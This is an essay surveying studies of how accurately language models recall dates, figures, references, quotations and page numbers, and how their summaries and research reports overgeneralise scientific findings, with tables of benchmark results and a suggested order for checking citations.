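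Older results give a different order. *Validating ChatGPT Facts through RDF Knowledge Graphs and Sentence Similarity* (2023) compared ChatGPT's statements with databases. For people, the errors mainly concerned numbers and dates, while nationalities and fields of work were often right. For places, ChatGPT did well on the country and time zone but badly on elevation, population and area. It got 55% of its facts about lakes wrong and 79% of its facts about cities right.

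The lists show which kinds of fact appeared most often among the errors, so a kind that ChatGPT states often will appear often even if its error rate is ordinary. This makes them weaker evidence than they seem that ChatGPT gets the gist right and the details wrong. Some frequent errors also involved no numbers, such as who influenced a person or who commanded a battle. Measurements, the main weakness for places in 2023, were among GPT-4o's more reliable answers in FactNet. The models, questions and marking all differ between the two studies, so it is unclear which of them changed the order.

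Sorting answers by subject doesn't make errors easier to predict. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, 47.5% of the answers about geography contained an error, compared with 35.3% of those about history. Someone who expected dates to cause most errors would probably have predicted the reverse. But a subject can include different kinds of fact, and a geography question may ask for an exact area or population.

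Models also have trouble with numbers in real conversations, for partly different reasons. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, checked 800 replies from 2023 chats and found faults in 31.4% of all replies and in 60% of those about mathematics and numbers. One faulty reply was to a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. Getting that puzzle wrong is an error of reasoning, and is little evidence of whether the model can recall a figure.

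In the 2023 biographies, Min and colleagues found that factual precision fell for claims later in the text. They suggest that early claims, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training text, and that early errors may lead to later ones. Writers usually put general facts first, so early claims also tend to be broader. Position, rarity and detail therefore change together, which makes their effects hard to separate in long answers.

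### What the wrong answers look like

Some wrong answers are near misses. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) includes a comparison with language models, based on 245 wrong answers to knowledge questions in Japanese. Many of these answers gave the wrong name but one of the right type, such as a different former prime minister of Japan. Such an answer gets the person wrong but the office and country right.

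The same analysis covers 375 wrong numerical answers, most of which had as many digits as the right answer. That is a weak kind of near miss, since 2,000 and 9,000 both have four digits. It may also be poor evidence about errors that models make without being told to. The answers came from HaluEval, a benchmark whose makers told ChatGPT to write plausible but false answers, and a plausible number will be about the right size.

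Shen and colleagues sorted the errors in their own test by type:

- 34% confused related people or things with similar names.
- 28% substituted one date for another, such as a date of death for a date of birth.
- 24% gave a wrong number in the right units.
- 14% had no clear source.

A substituted date is usually far from the correct one. If somebody lived to 70, giving their date of death as their date of birth gets the day, year and decade wrong, and often the century. The three dates that ChatGPT gave for Mark Bils were all in the right year, so giving only the year would have made each of them true.

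Two models with the same accuracy on full dates can differ widely in their accuracy on years, depending on which of these two kinds of error they make. Suppose each model gets 60 of 100 full dates right. If 30 of the first model's 40 errors are in the right year, its accuracy on years is 90%. If the second model mostly confuses births with deaths, and only 5 of its errors are in the right year, its accuracy on years is 65%.

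### Current tests of exact recall

Two of the main tests of exact recall are FACTS Parametric and SimpleQA Verified. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions in its public and private parts together, on matters such as a rapper's home town or the boiling point of triphosgene. Haas and colleagues made SimpleQA Verified by removing duplicates, wrong answers and some of the easier questions from SimpleQA, which left 1,000. The models in this table answered without searching:

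| Model | Right, SimpleQA Verified | Right, FACTS Parametric | Declined, FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1% | 76.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 63.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 55.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 51.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 16.0% | 67.6% |

Google DeepMind (2025) is the source for Gemini 3 Pro's score on SimpleQA Verified, which is about 17 points higher than the 54.5% it reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the previous generation. Scores on both tests are useful for comparing models and tracking progress, but they do not show how often an exact detail in an ordinary answer is right, because the tests' makers selected difficult questions.

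These tests measure recall only at the most specific level. They show almost nothing about coarser knowledge, because true but coarse answers earn no credit. In an example from the grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified, a paper has about 120,000 citations, and any figure from 118,000 to 122,000 counts as right. The reply "more than 50k" is true, but the grader records it as no attempt, just like "I don't know".

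One change that Haas and colleagues made to the grading gives a little evidence about the next level of detail. The original instructions required a number to match the true answer to its last significant figure. The new ones still require exact answers for counts up to 50, but typically allow an error of about 1% for numbers up to 10,000 and about 5% above that. One model answered that 8,333 people had served as United Nations volunteers in 2019, when the true figure was 8,282. That answer was wrong under the original instructions but is right under the new ones.

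This change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4, equivalent to about 20 more right answers. The change widened the range for only about 100 questions, so roughly a fifth of the answers to those questions seem to have been near misses, within a few per cent of the true figure. This is a rough estimate from one model, but it comes from marking answers to the same questions at two levels of precision, as a profile requires.

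The headline results for models released in 2026 measure overall recall, not accuracy at each level of detail. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, asks 6,000 questions in six subject areas and scores the answers on an index that deducts points for wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33, compared with 16 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 14 for Claude Opus 4.6. Exact recall is evidently still improving, but these figures cannot show whether the gap in accuracy between gist and detail is narrowing.

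Even the overall scores depend heavily on how often a model declines to answer. The research institute Epoch AI publishes its own runs of the test on its page *SimpleQA Verified*. When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models to answer and withdrew the scores it had measured without that instruction.

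A model's accuracy on the same facts, at the same level of detail, can also vary with how it is asked. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in their test but could not reliably recall 25% to 33% without reasoning. With reasoning, the models tested recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

### What "predictably" can mean

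When a specific answer implies a coarser claim, the coarser claim is always at least as accurate as the answer, whatever the model or subject. This isn't guaranteed when someone asks for the year and the full date separately, because the model may give 1897 to one question and a day in 1898 to the other. The separate answer about the year could then be the less accurate one.

More exact kinds of fact tend to be wrong more often, and the tendency is strong enough to help decide what to check first. Dates need checking before birthplaces, at least for a model like GPT-4o. But a rule that more exact claims are always riskier would have failed on FactNet's quantities and missed its errors about spouses and organisations. An editor who checks every figure but no names would therefore overlook many errors. Rarity can also affect accuracy more than the kind of fact does.

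The most demanding meaning is a curve that someone could measure on one model and apply to another. The results so far provide no evidence of such a curve, and simple arithmetic shows that the size of the drop cannot carry over in general. Accuracy at the coarser level cannot exceed 100%, so

drop ≤ 100% − fine accuracy

If unanswered questions count as failures, the drop in accuracy from gist to specific details on the FACTS Parametric questions can be at most 23.6 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 84 for GPT-5 mini. A 40-point drop measured on an older model may be impossible for a newer one.

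The share of errors that are near misses has a better chance of carrying over:

near-miss rate = (coarse accuracy − fine accuracy) ÷ (1 − fine accuracy)

Suppose a model gets 60% of full dates and 80% of years right. Half of its wrong dates are then near misses, with the right year but the wrong day or month. If a newer model gets 90% of full dates right and has the same near-miss rate, it should get 95% of years right. Its accuracy would drop by only 5 points from years to full dates, instead of 20, but that smaller drop is predictable from the near-miss rate.

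To test whether the rate is stable, a researcher could measure it for one model on one set of people, use it to predict a newer model's accuracy on years from that model's accuracy on full dates, and compare the prediction with the result. The prediction would fail if the newer model had stopped mixing up days but still confused people with similar names, because fewer of its remaining errors would be near misses.

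## References, quotations and page numbers

A reference is often the most specific thing in an AI answer. A reader can still learn roughly when somebody lived from a birth date that is off by a year, but an identifier with one wrong digit leads to a different paper or to nothing. Readers also use references to check the rest of the answer, so a faulty one can keep them from noticing other errors.

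### The claims inside one reference

A reference to a journal article with a page number makes several claims at once:

- the article exists
- its authors, title, journal and year are right
- its identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), leads to that article
- the relevant passage is on the cited page
- any quoted words appear there exactly
- the passage supports the statement in the answer

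Part of this list forms a detail ladder. If the cited page supports the statement, then the work supports it somewhere, and if the work supports it, the work exists:

P(cited page supports it) ≤ P(work supports it) ≤ P(work exists)

A reference's authors, journal and year are not part of the scale from gist to specific details. A patient reader may still find the right passage from a reference with the wrong year, and a reference with every detail correct may point to a paper unrelated to the statement.

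Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reproduces an example from a court filing. The filing cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real 2003 case, with the correct volume, court and year. It also attributes to the opinion the words "the duty to supervise is nondelegable", which do not appear there. The invented quotation fits the general principles in the *Zubulake* rulings, so its gist is about right. Looking up the case in a database would confirm the reference without revealing that the quotation is false.

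*Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on a dental exam and found that the validity of their references was independent of whether their answers were right.

### Existence and bibliographic details

The first well-known audits now serve mainly as history. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, recounts that in 2023 Walters and Wilder checked 636 references and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Since then, many assistants have gained web search, and a few models have begun to decline requests for references that they cannot supply reliably. Models that work from memory still invent many references, as four audits from 2026 show:

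| Audit | Web search | References or replies | Invented | Every checked detail right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, 26 models | off | 24,518 | 55.4% | 14.9% |
| Naser, 10 models | off | 69,557 | 41.7% | not measured |
| Bernstein and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 | available | 2,736 | 7.1% | 49.3% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, 3 models | on | 2,793 | not comparable | 50.9% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows doesn't measure how much search helps, because the tasks differ and none of the four audits ran the same questions with search on and off. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. In 50 of the passages, the original reference was made up, so there may have been no obvious real paper to find.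 Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, asked for orthopaedic treatment recommendations with references. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave the models a paper's title and first author and asked for the full record, which is a much easier task.

Naser's figure is probably too high. He counted a reference as invented if no database contained a close enough match, but a second check of 75 such references found that 8 were real. He also reports that every model invented more references when asked for recent work than when asked for classic work. That difference is plausible, but the published rates (74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for classic work) cannot both be right if the overall rate is 41.7%.

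Averages over many models also hide very large differences. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, the share of invented references ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Opus 4.8 achieved the low figure partly by declining 52.1% of the requests. Among the references it did supply, 21.3% were invented. Three other models show that finding a real paper and describing it correctly are separate abilities:

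| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors right, among these | Every detail right, among all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |

Most of the wrong author lists began with the correct first author and continued with invented co-authors. This is the drop from gist to specific details on a very small scale: "Smith and others" would have been true where "Smith, Jones and Lee" was false. Rao and Callison-Burch measured the same drop with search on. Accuracy was 90.7% when only the first author's surname had to match and 79.6% when all the surnames did. (The prompt had supplied the first author, and some of the mismatches were only differences in how names were written.)

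The details that models get wrong most often depend partly on how researchers mark them:

| Detail | Topaz and colleagues | Bernstein and colleagues | Rao and Callison-Burch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 95.8% | 92.8% | 88.3% |
| Journal or conference | 97.1% | 81.1% | 87.6% |
| Authors | 51.7% | 83.8% | 91.1% |
| Title | required | 69.3% | 80.6% |
| Page range | not checked | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Identifier | required | 62.7% | 75.5% |

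Topaz and colleagues calculated these rates only for references whose title and identifier already matched a real paper, which explains the high figures for year and journal. Identifiers and page ranges were often wrong in both of the other audits, as expected for long, arbitrary numbers. But the year, also a number, was usually right, and ChatGPT-5 made more frequent errors in titles than in page ranges, often by cutting a title short or blending two similar ones.

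Errors in these details tend to occur together. If errors in the seven details that Bernstein and colleagues checked were independent, multiplying the accuracy rates would give about 15% of references with no error. The actual share was 49%. Rao and Callison-Burch describe two kinds of failure that would produce this pattern. Sometimes a model gives the record of a different paper, so the authors, title and journal are all wrong, and sometimes it finds the right paper but gets one number wrong. One correct detail therefore makes the others more likely to be correct, but it is a weak reason to skip checking them.

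How well known a paper is matters more than which model describes it. Rao and Callison-Burch compared heavily cited papers, rarely cited ones, and papers from 2025 and 2026:

| Detail | Heavily cited | Rarely cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Page range | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| Gap | 5.5 points | 13.4 points | 25.6 points |

Obscurity lowers accuracy on both the year and the page numbers, but far more on the page numbers. Omissions counted as errors, so some of the gap may come from web pages that give a new article's year but not its page numbers. Of the three models, Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of all details right on recent papers, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy varied less between subjects, from 77.7% in medicine to 86.8% in materials science and quantum computing.

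Many of these errors arise when the model writes out the record, even though a correct record is available. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their entries against records from a bibliographic database, the share of entries with no error rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Asking for several references at once can make the results worse. In *PaperAsk* (2025), GPT-5 refused 66% of such requests, although it could find the same papers one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned as many entries as requested, but with invented details.

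Assistants that search the web often cite web addresses instead of publications. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems and found that 5% to 18% of the addresses did not open. Between 3% and 13% had no copy from any date in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so those pages probably never existed, although the archive is incomplete and a few may have been real. The worst system was a "deep research" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long reports and cited 113 addresses per question. In a larger test with three other models, the failure rate ranged from 5.4% for business questions to 11.4% for theology.

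Invented references also appear in published papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Arnold, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, confirmed 3 invented references at one computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026. These counts depend on checking by hand. Arnold and colleagues started with 464 suspicious references across several conferences and journals and confirmed only 30. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same audit, which had mistaken faults in text extracted from PDFs for invented references. For example, a lost space can make a genuine identifier look made up.

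### Altered quotations

A quotation can be wrong even when the source is real and the assistant has access to it. For research published in February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them about the news. According to Nieman Lab, 13% of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles were either altered or absent from the article.

Later that year, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries repeated the exercise in 14 languages for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). heise online's news report on the study, *European Broadcasting Union*, gives an example that falls between a quotation and a summary. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but that description wasn't in the cited source. Between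 the two rounds of BBC research, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. That suggests overall improvement, but the figure covers far more than quotations, so it can't show whether they became more accurate.

Computers can easily check exact wording, and some systems now reject any quotation that does not match its source. This removes invented words, but a accurate quotation may still not support the claim it accompanies. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with clinical claims whose quotations had passed such a check. By a lenient standard, the quotations supported 99.7% of the claims by Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% of those by GPT-5-mini. By a strict standard, the figures were 37.8% and 79.0%. Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5-mini, and its quotations met the strict standard for 59.3% of sentences under 25 words but only 28.1% of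 those with 35 words or more. A long sentence probably contains more details than a short quotation can support.

### Real works that do not support the statement

Most audits of references check only the bibliographic details. Topaz and colleagues and Bernstein and colleagues both note that they did not test whether the papers supported the statements that cited them, so a reference could pass every check in their audits and still be useless.

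*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined the references that three open-weight models gave when answering biomedical research questions. Nearly all of the cited works existed. Of 4,649 real references, however, 37.4% supported the statement, 46.7% supported it in part and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. Language models made these judgements, and a different judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but partial support was far more common than a wrong paper. A typical case of partial support might be a statement that a drug helped "adults over 65", with a reference to a trial in adults of all ages, which supports the claim that the drug helped but not the detail about age.

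### Page numbers

The page ranges in the bibliographic audits only show where an article begins and ends in its journal. A pinpoint reference gives the page that contains the evidence. Few studies measure the accuracy of pinpoint references directly, and there seems to be no large study of how often a model working from memory gives the right page for a passage in a book. The nearest evidence concerns numbered articles of law. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a test on Saudi and European data protection law, gpt-oss-120b was right 60% of the time and had a fabrication rate of 24%. The test included yes-or-no questions, so these rates do not measure pinpoint references alone. It also separates article numbers that do not exist from real but incorrect ones, which is useful because anyone can spot a nonexistent number from the table of contents.

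Two studies measured page accuracy with the document at hand. For Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, models read documents averaging about 40 pages and had to mark the passages behind their answers. These are the results for questions about a single document:

| Model | Needed pages that it cited | Answer score out of 100 | Good answer with a supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.8% | 85.3 | 69.3% |
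| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 86.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.5% | 87.6 | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 71.4 | 32.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.0% | 87.1 | 20.2% |

Qwen3.6-Plus answered as well as GPT-5.4 but cited only half of the needed pages, so the quality of an answer is a poor guide to the quality of its page references. The first column also overstates the quality of the references, because wrong pages cited alongside the right ones don't lower its figures.

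*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much worse results for six models on forms, letters, reports and scanned tables. An automatic test flagged from 44.7% of a model's page citations (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 61.2% (GPT-5.6 Luna). People who checked the flags confirmed 77% of them. If that proportion holds for every model, about 35% to 47% of each model's citations pointed to a page that did not fully support the claim. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the model alone can't explain the difference. Qian and colleagues also used harder documents, judged each citation separately and counted partial support as an error.

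Page numbers themselves cause some of the difficulty. The same sentence may be on different pages in the hardback and paperback of a book, and many e-books have no fixed pages. If a model learned a passage from a web copy, the training data may not have included its page number.

Even one file can have two sets of page numbers. If a book opens with 16 unnumbered pages, printed page 214 is the 230th page of the PDF. Either number could be correct, but a marker who expects the other will count it as wrong. Ma and colleagues avoid this by counting positions in the file. A researcher who wants to know what readers will experience should record both numbers. If a model's page numbers are always 16 too high, it has found the right passages but counted the pages differently.

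Software that turns a PDF into plain text may run the pages together or remove the headers and footers that contain the printed page numbers, so the model has the sentence but cannot tell which page it came from. Extraction can also lose evidence that supports a citation. Qian and colleagues built a checker that uses both the extracted text and an image of the cited page. With Gemini as the underlying model, it accepted 90% of correct citations. Without the image it accepted 60%, and better extraction software raised this only to 70%, because the text still lacked stamps, handwriting and the layout of tables.

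### A checking order

It saves time to start with the cheapest check and open the document only if the reference passes:

| Step | What to do | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | Search for the exact title in a catalogue or index | Invented works |
| 2. Details | Compare each detail with the catalogue and follow the identifier | Invented co-authors, blended titles, identifiers for other papers |
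| 3. Place | Open the cited edition at the cited page, then search the rest of the work if necessary | Wrong pages, works on another subject |
| 4. Wording | Compare any quotation word for word | Invented and altered quotations |
| 5. Support | Compare the passage with every detail of the statement | Sources that support only part of the statement, or none of it |

Agreement between models can speed up the first step, checking that the work exists. Naser found that when three or more models gave the same reference, the work existed 95.6% of the time. Such agreement is not evidence that the page number is correct or that the work supports the claim.

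Language models detect a wrong case in a legal citation much more reliably than a wrong page. Verma took genuine legal citations, changed either the case or only the page, and gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited case or page. They caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. They often accepted a wrong page because it was on the same topic. Stricter checkers also rejected valid citations. GPT-4o, for example, caught 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions but rejected 35% of the valid citations. Some of the missed pages may have supported the statement, since legal analysts who checked a small sample disagreed with 12% to 16% of the labels.

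The checker built by Qian and colleagues did far better on the faulty page citations in their own study. It caught 97% to 99% of them, but also rejected 5% to 12% of the good ones. Many of those claims concerned a name or figure that could simply be looked for on the page. It is harder to judge whether a page of a court opinion supports a legal argument, and a person should do that when the outcome matters.

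Suppose an answer has 20 references, each with a page number and a short quotation. The numbers below are invented, but the shares of references that exist, that have correct details and that support their claims are close to those in the audits of ChatGPT-5 and in *OpenBioRQ*. In one column, the checker discards a reference at its first fault, and in the other, the checker keeps it if they can correct the fault.

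| After checking | Right as written | Usable after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 |
| Existence | 18 | 18 |
| Details | 10 | 18 |
| Place | 6 | 15 |
| Wording | 5 | 15 |
| Full support | 3 | 7 |

Two of the 20 works cited do not exist. Eight of the references to the other 18 contain a wrong detail, which the checker can correct from a catalogue. Three works contain nothing relevant on any page, and in four others the passage is on a different page from the one cited. Two quotations have altered wording. Some references have more than one fault, so the left-hand column falls by less than these totals. Of the 15 works with a relevant passage, seven support the whole statement and eight only part of it.

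A checker who stopped after the first step would report that 90% of the references were good, although only 15% are right as written. The checker can still keep the eight partly supported statements by removing the unsupported detail from each or finding another source for it.

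## When the broad claim is the less reliable one

With references, the broad claim is usually safer, because a cited work exists more often than the cited page supports the statement. But a model that answers from documents can copy every figure correctly and still get the meaning wrong. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) describes a trial in which dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarised this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The claim contains no wrong figure, but better blood sugar over 26 weeks doesn't establish that a drug is safe or that it still works in the second year.

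### Coarsening and generalising

A writer can make a claim broader in two ways. Coarsening removes detail in such a way that the original still implies the new version, as when July 24, 1897 becomes the 1890s. Generalising extends a claim to more people, times or conditions than the original covered. Both may involve nothing more than deleting a few words, so the results look alike. Here is what happens when somebody deletes "over 65":

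| Original | Broader version | Does the original imply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some patients over 65 improved | Some patients improved | Yes |
| Most patients over 65 improved | Most patients improved | No, and the reverse doesn't hold either |
| All patients over 65 improved | All patients improved | No, but the broader version implies the original |

By the implication rule, a broader claim is at least as likely to be true as a narrower one when both are about "some" patients, but at most as likely when both are about "all" patients. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a drug works in patients over 65 and, if it does, a 70% chance that it also works in younger ones. The claim that it works in older patients then has a 90% chance of being true, and the claim that it works in patients of every age has a 63% chance. Strictly speaking, "all patients improved" is more specific than "all patients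 over 65 improved" because it would be true in fewer situations, though it looks like gist because it is short and contains no numbers.

Many statements about research are generics, meaning they contain neither "some" nor "all". In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) give the example "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" and note that it could refer to some, many or all people. The statement is a harmless, less specific version of a study's result if it means some people, but it is probably false if it means everyone.

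A summary can also overstate how certain a finding is. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) separates a claim's scope (what it covers) from its strength (how firmly it commits the writer). Changing "may help" to "helps" makes the claim stronger without changing its scope, and the original claim doesn't imply the stronger one.

### Copied details and composed conclusions

A model can usually copy dates, names and figures from a document, but it often has to compose the conclusion itself. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested this by questioning ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. They used up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. Twelve of the 40 answers contained errors, about 36 in all, and most of the errors involved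 no invented names or numbers. For example, the models presented a senator's opinion as fact and described an article as "written for a general audience" although nothing in it indicated that. Several answers also contained invented quotations. One person marked all the answers, and the questions covered a single topic, so the study is better evidence of what such errors look like than of how common they are.

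Errors in longer reports also tend to arise when a system synthesizes its material. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, coordinates several others. In one of these systems, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. Only about 31% of those were invented content and the rest were citation mistakes, so the orchestrator's inventions made up about 26% of all errors. This is much weaker evidence against synthesis than the 84.7% figure alone would be.

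Models also make mistakes when they extract details. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, agreed with a human coder on 72.1% of items, or 75.8% under more lenient marking. In a test reported in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), a model checked extracted data that contained ten wrong publication dates and marked nine of them as correct.

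Stronger models can do well at both tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found no invented or distorted statements in 75 answers about cancer research papers by GPT-5, or in 75 by Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only 75 answers per model, the true error rate for each could still be as high as about 4%. Two smaller models made a few errors, all misreadings of the papers' methods. The study counted omissions separately, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most. Omissions matter here because leaving out a qualifier can make the remaining claim false.

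Copying can protect broad claims from error too. The clinical claims in *Verifiable by Construction* often went further than their quotations, usually by adding information, such as when in pregnancy to start taking aspirin. But most of the missing support was elsewhere in the medical guidelines the models had read. For every model, fewer than 4% of the claims with quotations extended a recommendation to more people than the quotation covered. Guidelines state their recommendations in general terms, so the models had general conclusions to repeat. Broad claims are riskier when no source states the conclusion.

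### Overgeneralised summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often models broaden the findings of scientific papers. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as general if it was a generic, described the results in the present tense, or recommended an action. They counted a summary as an overgeneralisation if it contained a general conclusion and the original did not.

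These are the results for the newer models on 100 medical abstracts. "Narrowed" means that the abstract had a general conclusion and the summary did not:

| Model | Broadened, simple request | Broadened, told to avoid inaccuracies | Narrowed, simple request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% | 2% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% | 3% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested | 5% |
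| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% | 3% |

Twenty of the abstracts already had a general conclusion. Llama 3.3 broadened the conclusions of 71 of the other 80. Careless paraphrasing would not explain this, because it should narrow conclusions as well as broaden them. The older Claude 2 showed that pattern, broadening 10 of 200 abstracts and narrowing 13.

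Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse for every model tested except Claude, and nobody knows why. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and setting it to zero cut the odds of a general conclusion by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, while ChatGPT-4.5's did. That contrast is fragile because general conclusions appeared in nearly the same share of summaries from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (40%) and ChatGPT-4.5 (41%), compared with 20% of the abstracts. The two results fell on either side of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

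For the full articles, the researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those that medical experts write for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ detectably from the articles in how often they included a general conclusion. The models' odds of including one were 4.85 times the experts' odds. Odds are not probabilities, so if 30% of expert summaries contained a general conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would, which is just over twice the share. The comparison did not include a Claude model.

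The study compared each summary with its source but did not assess whether the broader claims were true. In one of its examples, a finding that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats became a claim that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which may well be correct. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a news item about the study, reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, which is a broader claim than the evidence allows.

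Models sometimes summarise at least as faithfully as people. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* rated models' scientific summaries of cancer research as 88.9% faithful and experts' plain-language summaries as 61.6%. The two sets covered different papers and were written for different readers, and experts writing for the public may add background that is true but absent from the paper. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, a small exploratory comparison, found about as many errors in models' summaries as in people's.

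A faithful summary can also repeat an exaggeration in the paper itself. Medical researchers call wording "spin" when it makes a trial's results look better than they are. According to *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, an earlier study of 22 models found that they were more susceptible to spin than people are. Some papers also contain fewer hedges than they used to. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in the abstracts of machine-learning papers after language models came into use.

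### Research agents built on newer models

Peters and colleagues provide limited evidence on newer models. They asked people and models to choose the best of four wordings for reporting a statistically significant result. Only 6% of the people chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment", but ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52% of its runs. DeepSeek-V3.1, like most of the people, usually chose "this study suggests". Each model had only about 50 runs, and choosing a wording from a list is different from writing a summary.

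Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied the reports that AI agents write after searching many sources. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. Their method takes the main conclusions from a report and searches the cited documents twice, once for evidence in favour of each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A language model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. These are the results on one of their four sets of research questions:

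| System | Materially smoothed (3 or more) | Severely smoothed (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Every system scored at least 22% for material smoothing on each of the four sets. QUEST, an open research agent, comes closest to reversing the usual pattern. Singha Roy and colleagues observe that its claims reproduce specifics faithfully but overstate their scope.

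Some of the smoothed conclusions extended a result beyond the setting studied, as the dulaglutide summary did. Others presented an open question as settled, such as a claim that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that it only reduces. A less obvious kind combined separate findings. One report recommended three techniques for making a model cheaper to run and said that together they would keep it fast. Each technique had worked in some setting, but none of the cited evidence tested all three at once. A reader could confirm that each technique works and still accept an unsupported claim about the combination.

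The scores are approximate. Two people marked 73 of the claims and gave the same score to 58% of them. One of them agreed with the language model on 62% of the claims it scored 3 or more. If that share held for every system, about 18% of Luna's conclusions and 58% of Gemini's would be confirmed cases, not counting any that the model missed.

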